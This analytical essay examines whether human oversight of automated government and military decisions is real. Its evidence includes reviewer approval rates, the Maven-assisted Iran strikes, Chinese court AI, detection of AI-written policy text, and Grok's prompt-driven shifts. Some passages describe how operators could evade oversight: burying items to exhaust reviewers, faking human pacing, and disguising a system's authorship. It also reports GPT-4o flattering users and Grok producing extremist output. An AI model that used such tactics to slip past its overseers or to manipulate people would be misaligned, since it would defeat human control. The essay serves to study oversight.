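Poland began profiling unemployed people in 2014. A program sorted each person into one of three groups based on their answers to a questionnaire, and the group determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Their reasons for leaving results unchanged included lack of time and fear of trouble with their superiors. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because the government had set the rules on personal data by ministerial regulation instead of by statute. The government dropped the scheme in 2019.

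Spain has two comparable tools. Police use VioGén to estimate the danger a woman faces from a violent partner. An audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 found that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. They could raise the score but not lower it, so the other 5% excludes cases where an officer thought the score was too high. The figure describes the version in use before Spain introduced VioGén 2 in January 2025. In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to assess whether a prisoner is likely to reoffend. Journalists reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with it in 3.2% of cases.

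American judges have followed automated recommendations less closely. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and cites other studies that found frequent overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a study of Kentucky judges who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool, then drifted back to their old habits.

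| System | Who could refuse | Share refused or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Polish unemployment profiling | Job-centre clerks | 0.58% |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Prison staff | 3.2% |
| VioGén, first version | Police officers | About 5%, upward only |
| US pretrial risk tool, one trial | Judges | 30% |

Differences in refusal rates may depend more on the officials than on the software. A judge has secure tenure and a professional duty to decide for himself, while a clerk works through a queue of cases under a supervisor. An autocrat has more formal freedom to refuse than any judge, but far more decisions to review. A low refusal rate may also mean that the system has learned to predict what the person wants.

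Agreement also doesn't prove influence, because a judge who agrees with a tool 70% of the time might have agreed with it nearly as often without seeing it. One laboratory study in *Man and machine* avoided this problem by asking participants for a prediction before and after they saw the algorithm's advice. The participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

### Why reviewers stop looking

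Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system has failed to flag.

Recent experiments suggest that people do follow wrong advice from automated systems, but how often varies a lot. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the American public who received advice from an AI decision-support system. When the advice was wrong, 9.0% of the public followed it, compared with 3.9% of the cadets. Overlooked problems would matter more to a ruler whose briefings come from a machine, but the experiment didn't test for them.

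The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. People who already had a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. In most offices, refusing a recommendation takes more work than clicking to approve it, because the reviewer has to give a reason, propose an alternative and perhaps argue with a colleague.

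An experienced minister reading about his own field may be harder to mislead than laboratory results suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the task and a reason to hurry. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the three that did find it in such experts found a much weaker effect. But expertise helps only when the expert reads the case, and Cigna's doctors never opened some patients' files.

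Habit may be a bigger problem than gullibility. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more lenient and 35% became stricter. The reviewers might have learned that the code was good, but their comments suggested they were putting in less effort, so the study favours habituation as the explanation.

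Anthropic, an AI company, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and that manual review can become habitual. Most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic also found that letting the agent proceed without asking each time matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and it made this the standard setting on several plans. A government could follow the same reasoning. Once approval has become a formality, officials reviewing efficiency will recommend abolishing it, and they may be right.

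A ruler who approves fewer decisions may still be in control. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises a study in which experienced users let the agent run for longer without approving each step, but interrupted it more often when something looked odd. A ruler might learn to supervise in the same way. An observer would want to know how often he interrupts the system and whether it stops when he does.

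Someone with access to the records could look directly for a decline in human review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether hard cases get no more time than easy ones. The second check seems especially useful, because even a fast reader with good judgment should slow down for a treaty. If a ruler's office returns treaties as quickly as routine letters, probably nobody there is reading the treaties.

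*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that these problems can build up long before anything goes visibly wrong. It uses the term "oversight saturation" for the state in which agents produce more than people can review. Operators can also exploit these problems. An operator who wanted a ruler to sign something objectionable could put it 1,400th in the day's pile. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or to fool them with harmless-looking summaries.

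### The war in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by Brennan's count for the Washington Institute, more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. They relied heavily on Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, which combines data from satellites, drones and other sources, marks possible targets and ranks the options for attacking them. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says Maven was used in almost all of the US strikes. Early in the war, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) called it unclear how, and how much, the military was using such tools.

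The formula depends on the number of reviewers, which doesn't seem to be public. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people had each worked 12 hours on the first day's 1,000 targets, they would have had a combined total of about 14 minutes per target, compared with 24 hours for 2,000 people.

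Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has said that 50 to 100 analysts needed six months to prepare a thousand targets in 2003, whereas one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. An opinion piece on the Kurdish news site Rudaw repeats the comparison. With a 40-hour week, the 2003 figures come to between 52 and 104 hours of work per target. One person working 12 hours a day for two weeks would have about ten minutes per target. Palantir sells the software, so Sankar has an incentive to make it sound fast. Much of the saved time was also clerical, since analysts used to spend most of their day collecting data from separate systems, so the shorter total doesn't prove that people spent less time thinking.

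The first day's total is also a poor guide because planners can prepare targets months in advance. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, notes that Israel announced strikes on 1,600 Hezbollah targets in 24 hours in September 2024, after which the figure fell to 280. In Iran, the American pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to CSIS figures cited by Al-Monitor (2026). A stockpile of reviewed decisions would probably produce a burst followed by a steep drop, so the sustained rate is a better guide to how fast people were reviewing new ones.

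The worst known failure came on the first day. Two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to a UN fact-finding mission. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that some analysts had noticed walls, a playground and sports markings in satellite images, but the main targeting database still listed the site as military. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), also citing Bloomberg, adds that Maven recommended the site as a target and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much.

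The platform apparently warned people that its data was old. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated alerts to recheck outdated intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, people in a hurry ignored warnings that could have saved the children. These claims come from anonymous officials, and as of late November the Pentagon hadn't published its inquiry.

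The Iran war is evidence of limited human review, but it does not show that Trump had become a figurehead. He ordered the attack, and nobody has suggested that Maven chose the war. Still, a ruler can keep full authority over whether to fight while losing most of his authority over whom the army kills. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says the systems are meant to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

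Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The extra checks may well prevent another Minab, but they don't increase the top line of the formula because they add no human time.

### Judges who have to explain themselves

China's courts are the closest example of an authoritarian state openly deciding what should happen when a person disagrees with a machine. Their software finds similar past cases, drafts documents and suggests outcomes. In July 2022 the South China Morning Post, citing an article by a Supreme People's Court official, reported that judges had to consult the AI on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. Courts in Jiangsu province have tried software that compares a draft judgment with similar cases and alerts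 the judge's superiors if the draft differs too much from them.

The Supreme People's Court's formal rules on AI, issued in December 2022, are more protective of judges. They forbid AI from deciding cases in a judge's place and treat its output as reference material. Judges may decline AI's help or stop using it at any time, and they remain responsible for the result.

Even when judges are free to depart from the software, an overworked judge will agree with it in doubtful cases if agreeing takes no work and disagreeing takes a written explanation that a superior may read. This is much like the participants who left mistakes alone when correcting them took effort. Requiring an explanation also has a legitimate purpose, because Chinese courts have long struggled with local favouritism and with different sentences for the same offence, and a judge who has taken a bribe should find it awkward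 to explain an unusual verdict.

The arrangement may strengthen the party leadership while it weakens judges. Whoever sets the software's standards can influence millions of cases without contacting the courts. If Chinese judges almost never departed from the AI, that would show they had lost real authority, but not whether the leadership, the operators or the patterns in old judgments now determined their rulings. National figures on how often judges depart from the software don't seem to be public.

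### Companies where AI writes the code

AI laboratories publish figures that no autocracy would, and they have handed more of their own work to AI than most organisations have. Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that the daily amount of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The news site Infobae, describing the filing, reported that engineers increasingly direct and review work instead of writing code line by line. If an engineer spent as many hours reading code as in 2024, a piece that got an hour of attention then would now get less than 80 seconds.

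The same month, Google DeepMind reported that AI also wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the technology site Decrypt. The two figures could both be true of the same company, because one measures who wrote the code and the other measures whether a person was involved.

A government might similarly announce that AI drafts 90% of its decrees, or that humans take part in 88% of them. Neither figure would measure how often a person's involvement changed the result. Managers at both companies can also check code without reading every line, by running it, but a ruler has no equivalent way to test a decree before issuing it.

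### When the law counts a human as involved

Courts and regulators have had to decide what separates real involvement from a signature, because some legal rights depend on it. Since February 5, 2026, Article 22C of the UK's data protection law, the UK GDPR, has given people safeguards when software alone makes a significant decision about them. They can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the safeguards don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even where AI materially influenced the result. An authority that wants to avoid these safeguards therefore has a reason to put a person at the end of the process.

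European regulators' guidance on the EU's version of the law requires more than token oversight, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan, even though the lender formally makes that decision.

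*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* turns such requirements into principles for designing an office. Overseers must know that they are allowed to override the system, and their training must include cases where the system is wrong. They need information about the system's confidence and limits at the moment of decision. Where managers measure people by throughput, overriding must not damage an overseer's career. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many PXDX cases they had cleared, which would have made that last principle difficult to meet.

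English law has an older test, based on what an official tried to find out before deciding. In the 1970s, voters in Tameside, near Manchester, elected a council that wanted to keep its grammar schools despite a government-approved plan to the contrary. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education secretary thought the new council couldn't select pupils in time and ordered it to carry out the old plan. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The secretary had not established whether the council could manage without the teachers.

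Huq argues that this duty to inquire should apply to officials who rely on AI, and that they should ask whether the system is suitable and reliable as well as whether the facts of the case are right. An official could then spend an hour on a file and still fail the test because he never asked how often the software was wrong. But courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made, so an official can be fairly incurious and stay within the law. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* adds that an official who defers too much may have unlawfully handed over, possibly to a software supplier, a discretion that the statute gave to him.

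No court will apply these tests to an autocrat, but an observer can ask the same questions. A leaked file would be good evidence that somebody was in control if it showed that the ruler's office asked for the system's error rate, received it and sent back some of the cases, but a signature alone is weak evidence.

### Ruling by sample

This sign most often wrongly suggests that a ruler is a figurehead because a ruler who sets the rules can check a sample of the results. Suppose the system makes 2,000 decisions a day and 5% of them go against his wishes. If he reads 60 chosen at random, he has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one of the bad ones. At 12 minutes each, this would take him 12 hours. By repeating it once a month, he could have a reasonable idea of what his government was doing, even though dividing a 12-hour day by 2,000 decisions would leave him only 21.6 seconds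 for each.

Sampling works badly when one decision matters more than all the others. If the system appoints a disloyal commander of the palace guard and gets the other 1,999 decisions right, a sample of 60 has a 3% chance of including the appointment. Sampling also works only if the sample is random. A ruler who asks the system to pick 60 typical cases is letting it choose which of its decisions he reviews.

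Fast decisions on routine matters such as pension payments are weak evidence that a ruler has become a figurehead. They deserve more attention when they concern appointments, arrests, military orders or large sums of money, and when each case seems to depend on its own details. Even then, the ruler may have delegated the work to people he trusts.

Operators can slow a system's output to make it look human, so normal reaction times and sleeping hours do not prove that people are reviewing its decisions. Operators could hold back each decision for a plausible number of days, release nothing at night and stop work during the ruler's holidays. These delays would do little harm in tax administration but a great deal in air defence or a currency crisis, so speed is harder to hide where a rival also acts quickly.

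Delaying decisions doesn't change the daily total, however. If 2,000 enter the queue each day, 2,000 a day eventually have to leave it, and the staff have no more hours to read them than before. To defeat the formula, the operators would have to conceal some decisions, merge them into a few long decrees or employ people to sit at the desks. If an observer could get only one number, a year's total would therefore probably be more useful than the time of any single order.

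## Consistent policy that no one can be shown to have written

A yearly total can show that a government issues more decisions than its officials could read, but not who thought of them. When people make policy, they usually leave evidence of who wrote it. Drafts circulate, and someone who dislikes one leaks it. A finance ministry writes rules in terms of revenue and liabilities, while an interior ministry writes about public order. Officials claim credit for measures that work and blame colleagues for the rest. Disagreements can appear even in censored newspapers. In December 1954 the Soviet party's *Pravda* demanded priority for heavy industry, while the government's *Izvestia* gave more weight to consumer goods. Within two months Georgy Malenkov, the premier who had championed consumer goods, lost his post.

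If one automated system drafted policy for every ministry, much of this evidence could disappear without anyone trying to hide it. Ministries would have less need to send each other drafts for comment, so fewer people would have anything to leak. The system would probably use much the same vocabulary for fisheries as for prisons. It could compare each new rule with existing ones and remove the conflicts that reveal separate authors. A minister who had only approved the text would have little to say about why it was written that way.

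Sharing a system doesn't guarantee consistent policy across ministries. If the finance ministry tells the system to save money and the defence ministry tells it to buy tanks, they will get different drafts. The ministries would still be making policy, and only their prose would converge. Operators could also disguise the system's authorship by having it imitate each ministry's old style and assigning an official to take credit for each measure. Fake leaks and quarrels would be harder to keep up for years, because the officials would have to remember their invented disagreements.

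### Four measures of coherence

An observer who has a government's published decrees can start with how similar the ministries' texts are. One way is to take equal-sized samples from two ministries, delete the standard legal formulas and list every five-word sequence in each sample. Then:

Similarity = sequences found in both samples ÷ distinct sequences found in either

If each sample has 10,000 distinct sequences and 950 occur in both, the similarity is 950 ÷ 19,050, or about 5%. This measure catches copied phrases. But a language model can write two decrees in the same style without reusing phrases, so the observer should also compare how often each ministry uses ordinary words.

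Text matching of this kind already works on censored media. *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (Waight, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used it to find articles that the government had written and newspapers had to reprint. According to Stanford SCCEI's summary, *Speaking with One Voice*, the study looked for similar articles that appeared on the same day in at least 10 of 46 newspapers. It then checked the pattern against leaked propaganda directives.

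Another measure is the delay between a decree and the detailed rules that put it into effect, most simply measured as the share of decrees that get their rules within 90 days. If 12 of 40 decrees met that deadline three years ago and 34 of 40 do now, the share has risen from 30% to 85%. The observer has to leave out decrees less than 90 days old, because their rules may still arrive in time. A shorter delay also has innocent explanations. A ministry may have prepared the rules in advance, and a state that used AI to help draft its laws, as the United Arab Emirates plans to, could issue rules faster with ministers still fully in charge.

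An observer can measure contradictions by picking pairs of rules from different agencies that cover the same subject and having two people read each pair independently. A customs office might require importers to keep records for five years while a data office requires them to delete the same records after three. The contradiction rate is the share of pairs that conflict. A fall from 14 conflicts in 200 pairs to 2 in 200 would be unlikely to be chance, though a competent new cabinet secretary could also explain it.

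The last indicator is the share of policies with a named sponsor, meaning an identifiable official who argued for the policy in public before the government adopted it. Signing the policy doesn't count, and neither does praising it afterwards, when anyone can claim credit for a success. The share may be low from the start in a dictatorship where officials credit every good idea to the leader.

The delay and the contradiction rate are more informative together than separately. People who write rules in a hurry tend to contradict each other, and consulting other departments to prevent this takes time. A government that suddenly became both much faster and much more consistent would have found some way around that trade-off. Software could explain the change, but so could a ruler putting one trusted deputy in charge of everything.

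### Estimating how much text machines wrote

None of these four measures shows whether software wrote anything. To estimate that, researchers use the fact that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, favour some words more than people do. Suppose that 1% of the sentences in a ministry's old press releases contain the word "crucial", that 6% do when a language model writes the releases, and that 2% do this year. If this year's releases are a mixture of the two, the AI share *s* must satisfy:

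2% = (1 − *s*) × 1% + *s* × 6%

The share is 20%. A single word could mislead, because a minister may just like using it. The researchers therefore look for the share that best fits the frequencies of all the words together.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, applied this method to 687,241 complaints to a US financial regulator, 537,413 corporate press releases, 304 million job postings and 15,919 press releases from United Nations country teams. They counted text that a model had generated or substantially changed, but not text in which it had only fixed spelling and grammar. The estimated AI share of the UN releases rose from 3.1% in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024. By then the share was about 18% for the complaints and 24% for corporate releases on one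 of the press-release services. The share for small firms' job postings had reached just under 10% by October 2023.

Liang and colleagues also tested the method on mixtures with a known share of AI text, and its estimates were slightly high. UN releases with no AI text came out at 2.5%, and a mixture that was 10% AI came out at 13.1%. If the same bias applied in late 2024, the UN's 13.7% would correspond to a true share of nearly 11%. The method also misses AI text that people edited heavily or that a model wrote in a convincingly human style, and this error is hard to measure. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest reading their estimates as a lower bound.

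In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures for the British and Swedish parliaments. They had language models summarise 1,400 older texts from each country and write new versions from the summaries, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the new versions. The classifier gives every word and word pair a positive or negative weight and adds up the weights. A positive total means that the text is probably AI-written. They ran it on 4,209 British written statements, which ministers use to announce government business, and 13,565 motions by members of the Swedish parliament.

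| Texts | Flagged as a whole | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|
| UK statements, 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% |
| UK statements, January to April 2026 | 2.12% | 15.45% |
| Swedish motions, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| Swedish motions, 2025–26 | 6.47% | 9.43% |

The flags in the two earlier periods are almost certainly false alarms, because ChatGPT wasn't yet available. Suvanto and colleagues found no text in either country that disclosed the use of a language model. The British figures are closer to what an observer of an autocracy would want, since the statements come from the executive.

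Such estimates are much better for collections than for single documents. If the classifier still wrongly flags 2.35% of human-written British statements, an analyst can correct for that and estimate that roughly 13% of the 2026 statements contain AI text. But about one in eight of the flagged statements would be a mistake, and the analyst couldn't tell which ones. Small edits can also change a short text's score a lot, because the classifier has few words to add up. One AI-written sentence on foreign policy scored 13.6. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK" cut the score to 8.8, and swapping a few more words cut it to 2.94, below the study's 5.0 threshold for labeling a British paragraph as human-written or AI-written.

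A closed regime makes this harder. Outsiders can take human-written text from its old gazettes, but if the government has secretly built its own model, they have no sample of that model's writing. Text from a commercial model might be a tolerable substitute, though nobody could check whether it was.

### Drafting is not deciding

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would only show where the words came from, not who decided the policy. In Britain, a small office of government lawyers, the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, drafts nearly all government bills, but ministers decide what the bills should do. A minister who gives a chatbot six demands and checks that the draft meets them is using it the same way. A clerk could also write up a system's decision in his own words, and no detector would reveal that the system had made it.

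A system that drafts a decree can end up deciding policy when its instructions leave something important open. If a minister asks for "a suitable penalty" and the system writes in ten years' imprisonment, the system has chosen the penalty unless the minister considers it. An observer would need the instructions and the earlier drafts, as well as the decree, to find out who chose the ten years.

### The tariff formula of April 2025

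In April 2025 many people thought the US government had taken its trade policy from a chatbot. On April 2 Donald Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on dozens of countries. The Washington Examiner's *Did ChatGPT write US tariff policy?* (2025) recounts that the journalist James Surowiecki worked out that evening how the government had calculated the rates. It had divided the US trade deficit with each country by the value of US imports from that country. For Indonesia, $17.9 billion divided by $28 billion gave 64%, and the announced tariff was half of that, 32%.

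The government then published a more impressive formula, which, before the halving, amounts to this:

Tariff rate = trade deficit ÷ (ε × φ × imports)

Here ε is how strongly imports respond to prices, and φ is how much of a tariff gets passed on into import prices. The US Trade Representative's office set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) pointed out that these multiply to 1, so the formula gives the same answer as Surowiecki's division.

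Users of the social network X asked several chatbots for an easy way to set tariffs that would deal with trade deficits, and reported getting much the same formula. The tariff list also included Heard Island and McDonald Islands, which have no permanent human population, and some people thought this looked like a machine's mistake. Two days after the announcement, Fortune's *Trump's tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols* (2025) called AI the "best guess so far" about the formula's origin.

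The chatbots' answers resembled the government's method less than they seemed to. The Examiner quotes two answers from ChatGPT, and only one matches that method. The other, like Claude's answer, divides the deficit by total trade (imports plus exports), which for Indonesia would give 47% instead of 64%. The users had also asked for something easy and mentioned trade deficits, and a person given the same question might well suggest the same ratio. The match is therefore poor evidence that the method came from a chatbot.

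Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick denied that the administration had used AI to draw up the tariff list, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick says AI wasn't used to calculate Trump's tariffs*. He explained the inclusion of the penguins' islands by saying that "there are no countries left off", although the list omitted Russia and a few others. Lutnick had an obvious reason to deny using AI, so his denial is weak evidence.

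Reporting from inside the White House is better evidence. The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump's whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025) describes how aides from several agencies spent weeks on options, many of them more sophisticated than the simple formula that was adopted. Two people familiar with the talks said Trump personally selected the formula, and he settled the final plan less than three hours before announcing it. The Post couldn't establish who had proposed the formula, but noted that it resembled a method Trump's adviser Peter Navarro had published during the first Trump administration, before ChatGPT existed.

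A 2026 book by New York Times reporters Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan describes Trump working out the rates with Peter Navarro, then disowning them as Peter's stupid numbers (with an expletive) once the criticism began, according to Herald Business' *New York Times White House reporters publish 'Regime Change'*.

All of this points to a human decision, though it doesn't rule out that someone on the staff consulted a chatbot. It is still not known who set φ at 0.25. The economist Brent Neiman, whose research the government cited for φ, wrote in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that he would have used about 0.95 and didn't know where 0.25 came from. His figure would have made the calculated rates about a quarter as high. Perhaps somebody picked 0.25 because it cancels the 4, but that is a guess.

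The tariffs are a poor example of authorless policy, because they left behind rejected options, anonymous leaks and a public search for someone to blame, as human policy-making normally does. The first inside account appeared in Washington after three days, but in a country without a free press, the chatbot theory might have gone unchallenged for years.

### Party documents written by committee

The main rival explanation for uniform, unsigned policy is that a group of people wrote it and the regime doesn't publish their names. China's ruling party does this routinely. According to China Daily (2026), the Politburo decided in January 2025 to set up a drafting group, led by Xi Jinping, for documents that included the party's recommendations for the next five-year plan. The party adopted the recommendations on October 23, after more than eight months of drafting, according to Xinhua's *Key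 things to know about formulation of recommendations* (2025). Outsiders who read the recommendations can't tell which official wrote which paragraph.

Party newspapers use collective authors too. Tsai and Kao's *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda* lists more than 20 writing teams that publish under pseudonyms, many of which look like an ordinary journalist's name. One of the best known, Zhong Sheng, sounds like "voice of China" and appears on commentaries about foreign affairs (China Media Project, *Pen Names for Power Struggles*, 2022). Party insiders can read the pseudonyms as a code for which unit is speaking. Cold War analysts looked for similar guidance in unsigned Soviet editorials.

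RAND's *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* describes how leaders argue over set phrases in internal channels and publish only the version they have ostensibly agreed on. Lower officials then repeat it word for word to show loyalty. Documents from Chinese ministries would therefore have scored high on similarity long before anyone there used a chatbot. The Chinese text used to train language models also includes a lot of state media, so the models' prose may already resemble the party's.

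For these reasons, a high score is very weak evidence, and an observer should look for a change from the regime's own past. But even a large change can have a human cause. According to Stanford SCCEI, the share of front-page articles in Chinese party newspapers that came from government scripts rose from 6.7% in 2012 to 20.3% in 2021. This was before ChatGPT's release, and the researchers attribute the rise to tighter central control under Xi, which is nearly the opposite of a ruler losing power.

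Comparing ministries can account for some of these causes. Suppose only half the ministries start using a drafting system. If similarity rises from 8% to 20% among those ministries and from 8% to 10% among the rest, a general tightening of control probably explains about 2 points of the first group's rise, and the other 10 need another explanation. Procurement notices might show which ministries bought the system. But the government may have started with the ministries it already controlled most closely, and a shared drafting tool could produce the same 10 points while every minister still made his own decisions.

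Central drafting groups also have limits that software doesn't. They are slow, and they work on a small number of important documents, while individual agencies write minor rules such as those on fishing net sizes. A few dozen people couldn't write thousands of consistent minor regulations in a month. If that many appeared so quickly, and ministries with opposed interests also stopped contradicting each other on matters where the leadership had given no instructions, a hidden committee would be a much less convincing explanation.

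People inside the government may be the best source. Chinese officials can often tell which unit stands behind a pseudonym, even when foreigners can't. If defectors from several ministries had always known whom to lobby about a draft, but none could say who was writing the new ones, their testimony would be better evidence than any similarity score. The ruler could still have moved the work to a small secret staff.

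## Policy reversals that leaders cannot explain

A policy reversal gives outsiders another chance to find the people behind a government's decisions. When people make the policy, somebody must have argued for the change, and somebody else has usually lost the argument. If a ruler bans private tutoring in March and subsidises it in June, his education minister may lie about the reason but probably knows it. If an automated system made both decisions and the ruler only signed them, the minister may know only what the two decrees say.

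### How software can reverse a policy

An automated system may start making different decisions because its operators install a new model, edit its instructions or give it different data, or because a number it depends on crosses a cutoff. In all these cases, a policy can be reversed without anyone having concluded that the old one was wrong.

A new version of a language model may answer the same question differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared how two versions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answered questions about abortion. In February 2026, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the opening question and to the first follow-up that pressed for a view. In July, Grok 4.3 answered conservatives more often, and its positions had also changed.

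Some model updates have effects that surprise even the supplier. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which began flattering people so heavily that many called it unusable. The company withdrew the update after a week, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts. If several ministries shared a model, an observer would see many policies change on about the same date when a new version arrived. If the operators then went back to the old version, the old policies would return together. Human governments rarely restore a whole set of abandoned policies within a week.

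Operators can change a language model's behavior in minutes by rewriting its system prompt, a text that the model receives before every conversation. Policy reversals caused this way would probably share a theme. An instruction to give more weight to public order, for example, might affect decisions on parole, protest permits and football crowds on the same day. A ruler who demanded more order from his ministers would get similar changes, but some ministries would respond sooner than others.

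A change in the data is harder to spot because it may have no clear date. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models 51 political questions, had them read long texts by political and historical figures, and then asked again. Grok 4's stated position shifted in 27.2% of cases and GPT-5's in 13.5%. When the models chose their own reading through web research, their stated positions shifted less. A government system that accumulated months of files might drift similarly, and an observer would see policy move gradually with no update, speech or crisis to explain it.

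A cutoff can produce a large change in policy when conditions have barely changed. If a system imposes a curfew whenever a district's unrest score reaches 70, a rise from 69 to 70 is enough to put the district under curfew. An observer who could reconstruct the score would find that curfews start at the same level in every district.

People also move the cutoffs, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that autocrats will have to keep doing so. If a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people to find ten real threats, it will wrongly flag about 10,000 others. A regime that arrests them all creates new enemies, but if it raises the cutoff, it will miss some of the ten. The paper expects cycles of tightening and abrupt loosening, which it calls "threshold whiplash". A ruler who ordered each change would have a good reason for it, even if he never gave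 it in public.

### Several reversals in the same week

A single unexplained reversal is weak evidence, but several at once, on unrelated subjects and soon after a system update, would be much stronger. Suppose a government reverses 12 policies a year at random times. The chance that four or more reversals fall in a particular week is about 1 in 10,000. The chance that this happens in at least one week of the year is about 1 in 200, so an observer should establish the date of the update before looking for a cluster.

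Human leaders reverse policies in clusters after budgets, party congresses and cabinet reshuffles, and a new chief adviser might overturn four policies in his first week. The ruler may also have ordered the update to the automated system to get the new policies.

Outsiders may be able to date some updates from public records. Since March 2022, as Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, China has required large platforms to register recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion, and to revise the filing when the system changes, but these rules cover companies' products and would be unlikely to apply to a system in the leader's own office. Suppliers of commercial models usually announce new versions, however, and if the government used one of those models, outsiders could put the same policy questions to the old and new versions. If the answers on fishing quotas, visas and school exams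 changed in the same direction as the government's policies, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

### What happened when xAI edited Grok

The New York Times has done something like this with Grok. It put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the different system prompts xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Under the instructions of May 16, 2025, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, Musk complained about an answer that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, and promised to fix it. By July 6, xAI had instructed Grok to be "politically incorrect", and under those instructions it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

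Some of the changes happened within days. On July 8, Grok answered that the number of genders was potentially infinite, and on July 11, after another edit, it answered that there were two. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes a change with an especially clear cause. When a user asked for the greatest threat to Western civilization, Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a frequent concern of his.

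The edits also had effects that Musk presumably didn't want. By July 11, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the questions but left on about a third, mostly on social issues, according to the Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Some of that may be noise, since chatbots often vary their answers. But side effects like these could help an observer, because a ruler who wanted a more conservative government would be unlikely to order a third of its policies to move left.

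Even Elon Musk, who owns Grok, couldn't always get the behaviour he wanted from it. In the day after an update late on July 7, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI apologised and blamed outdated code for making Grok susceptible to extremist posts on X. Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025).

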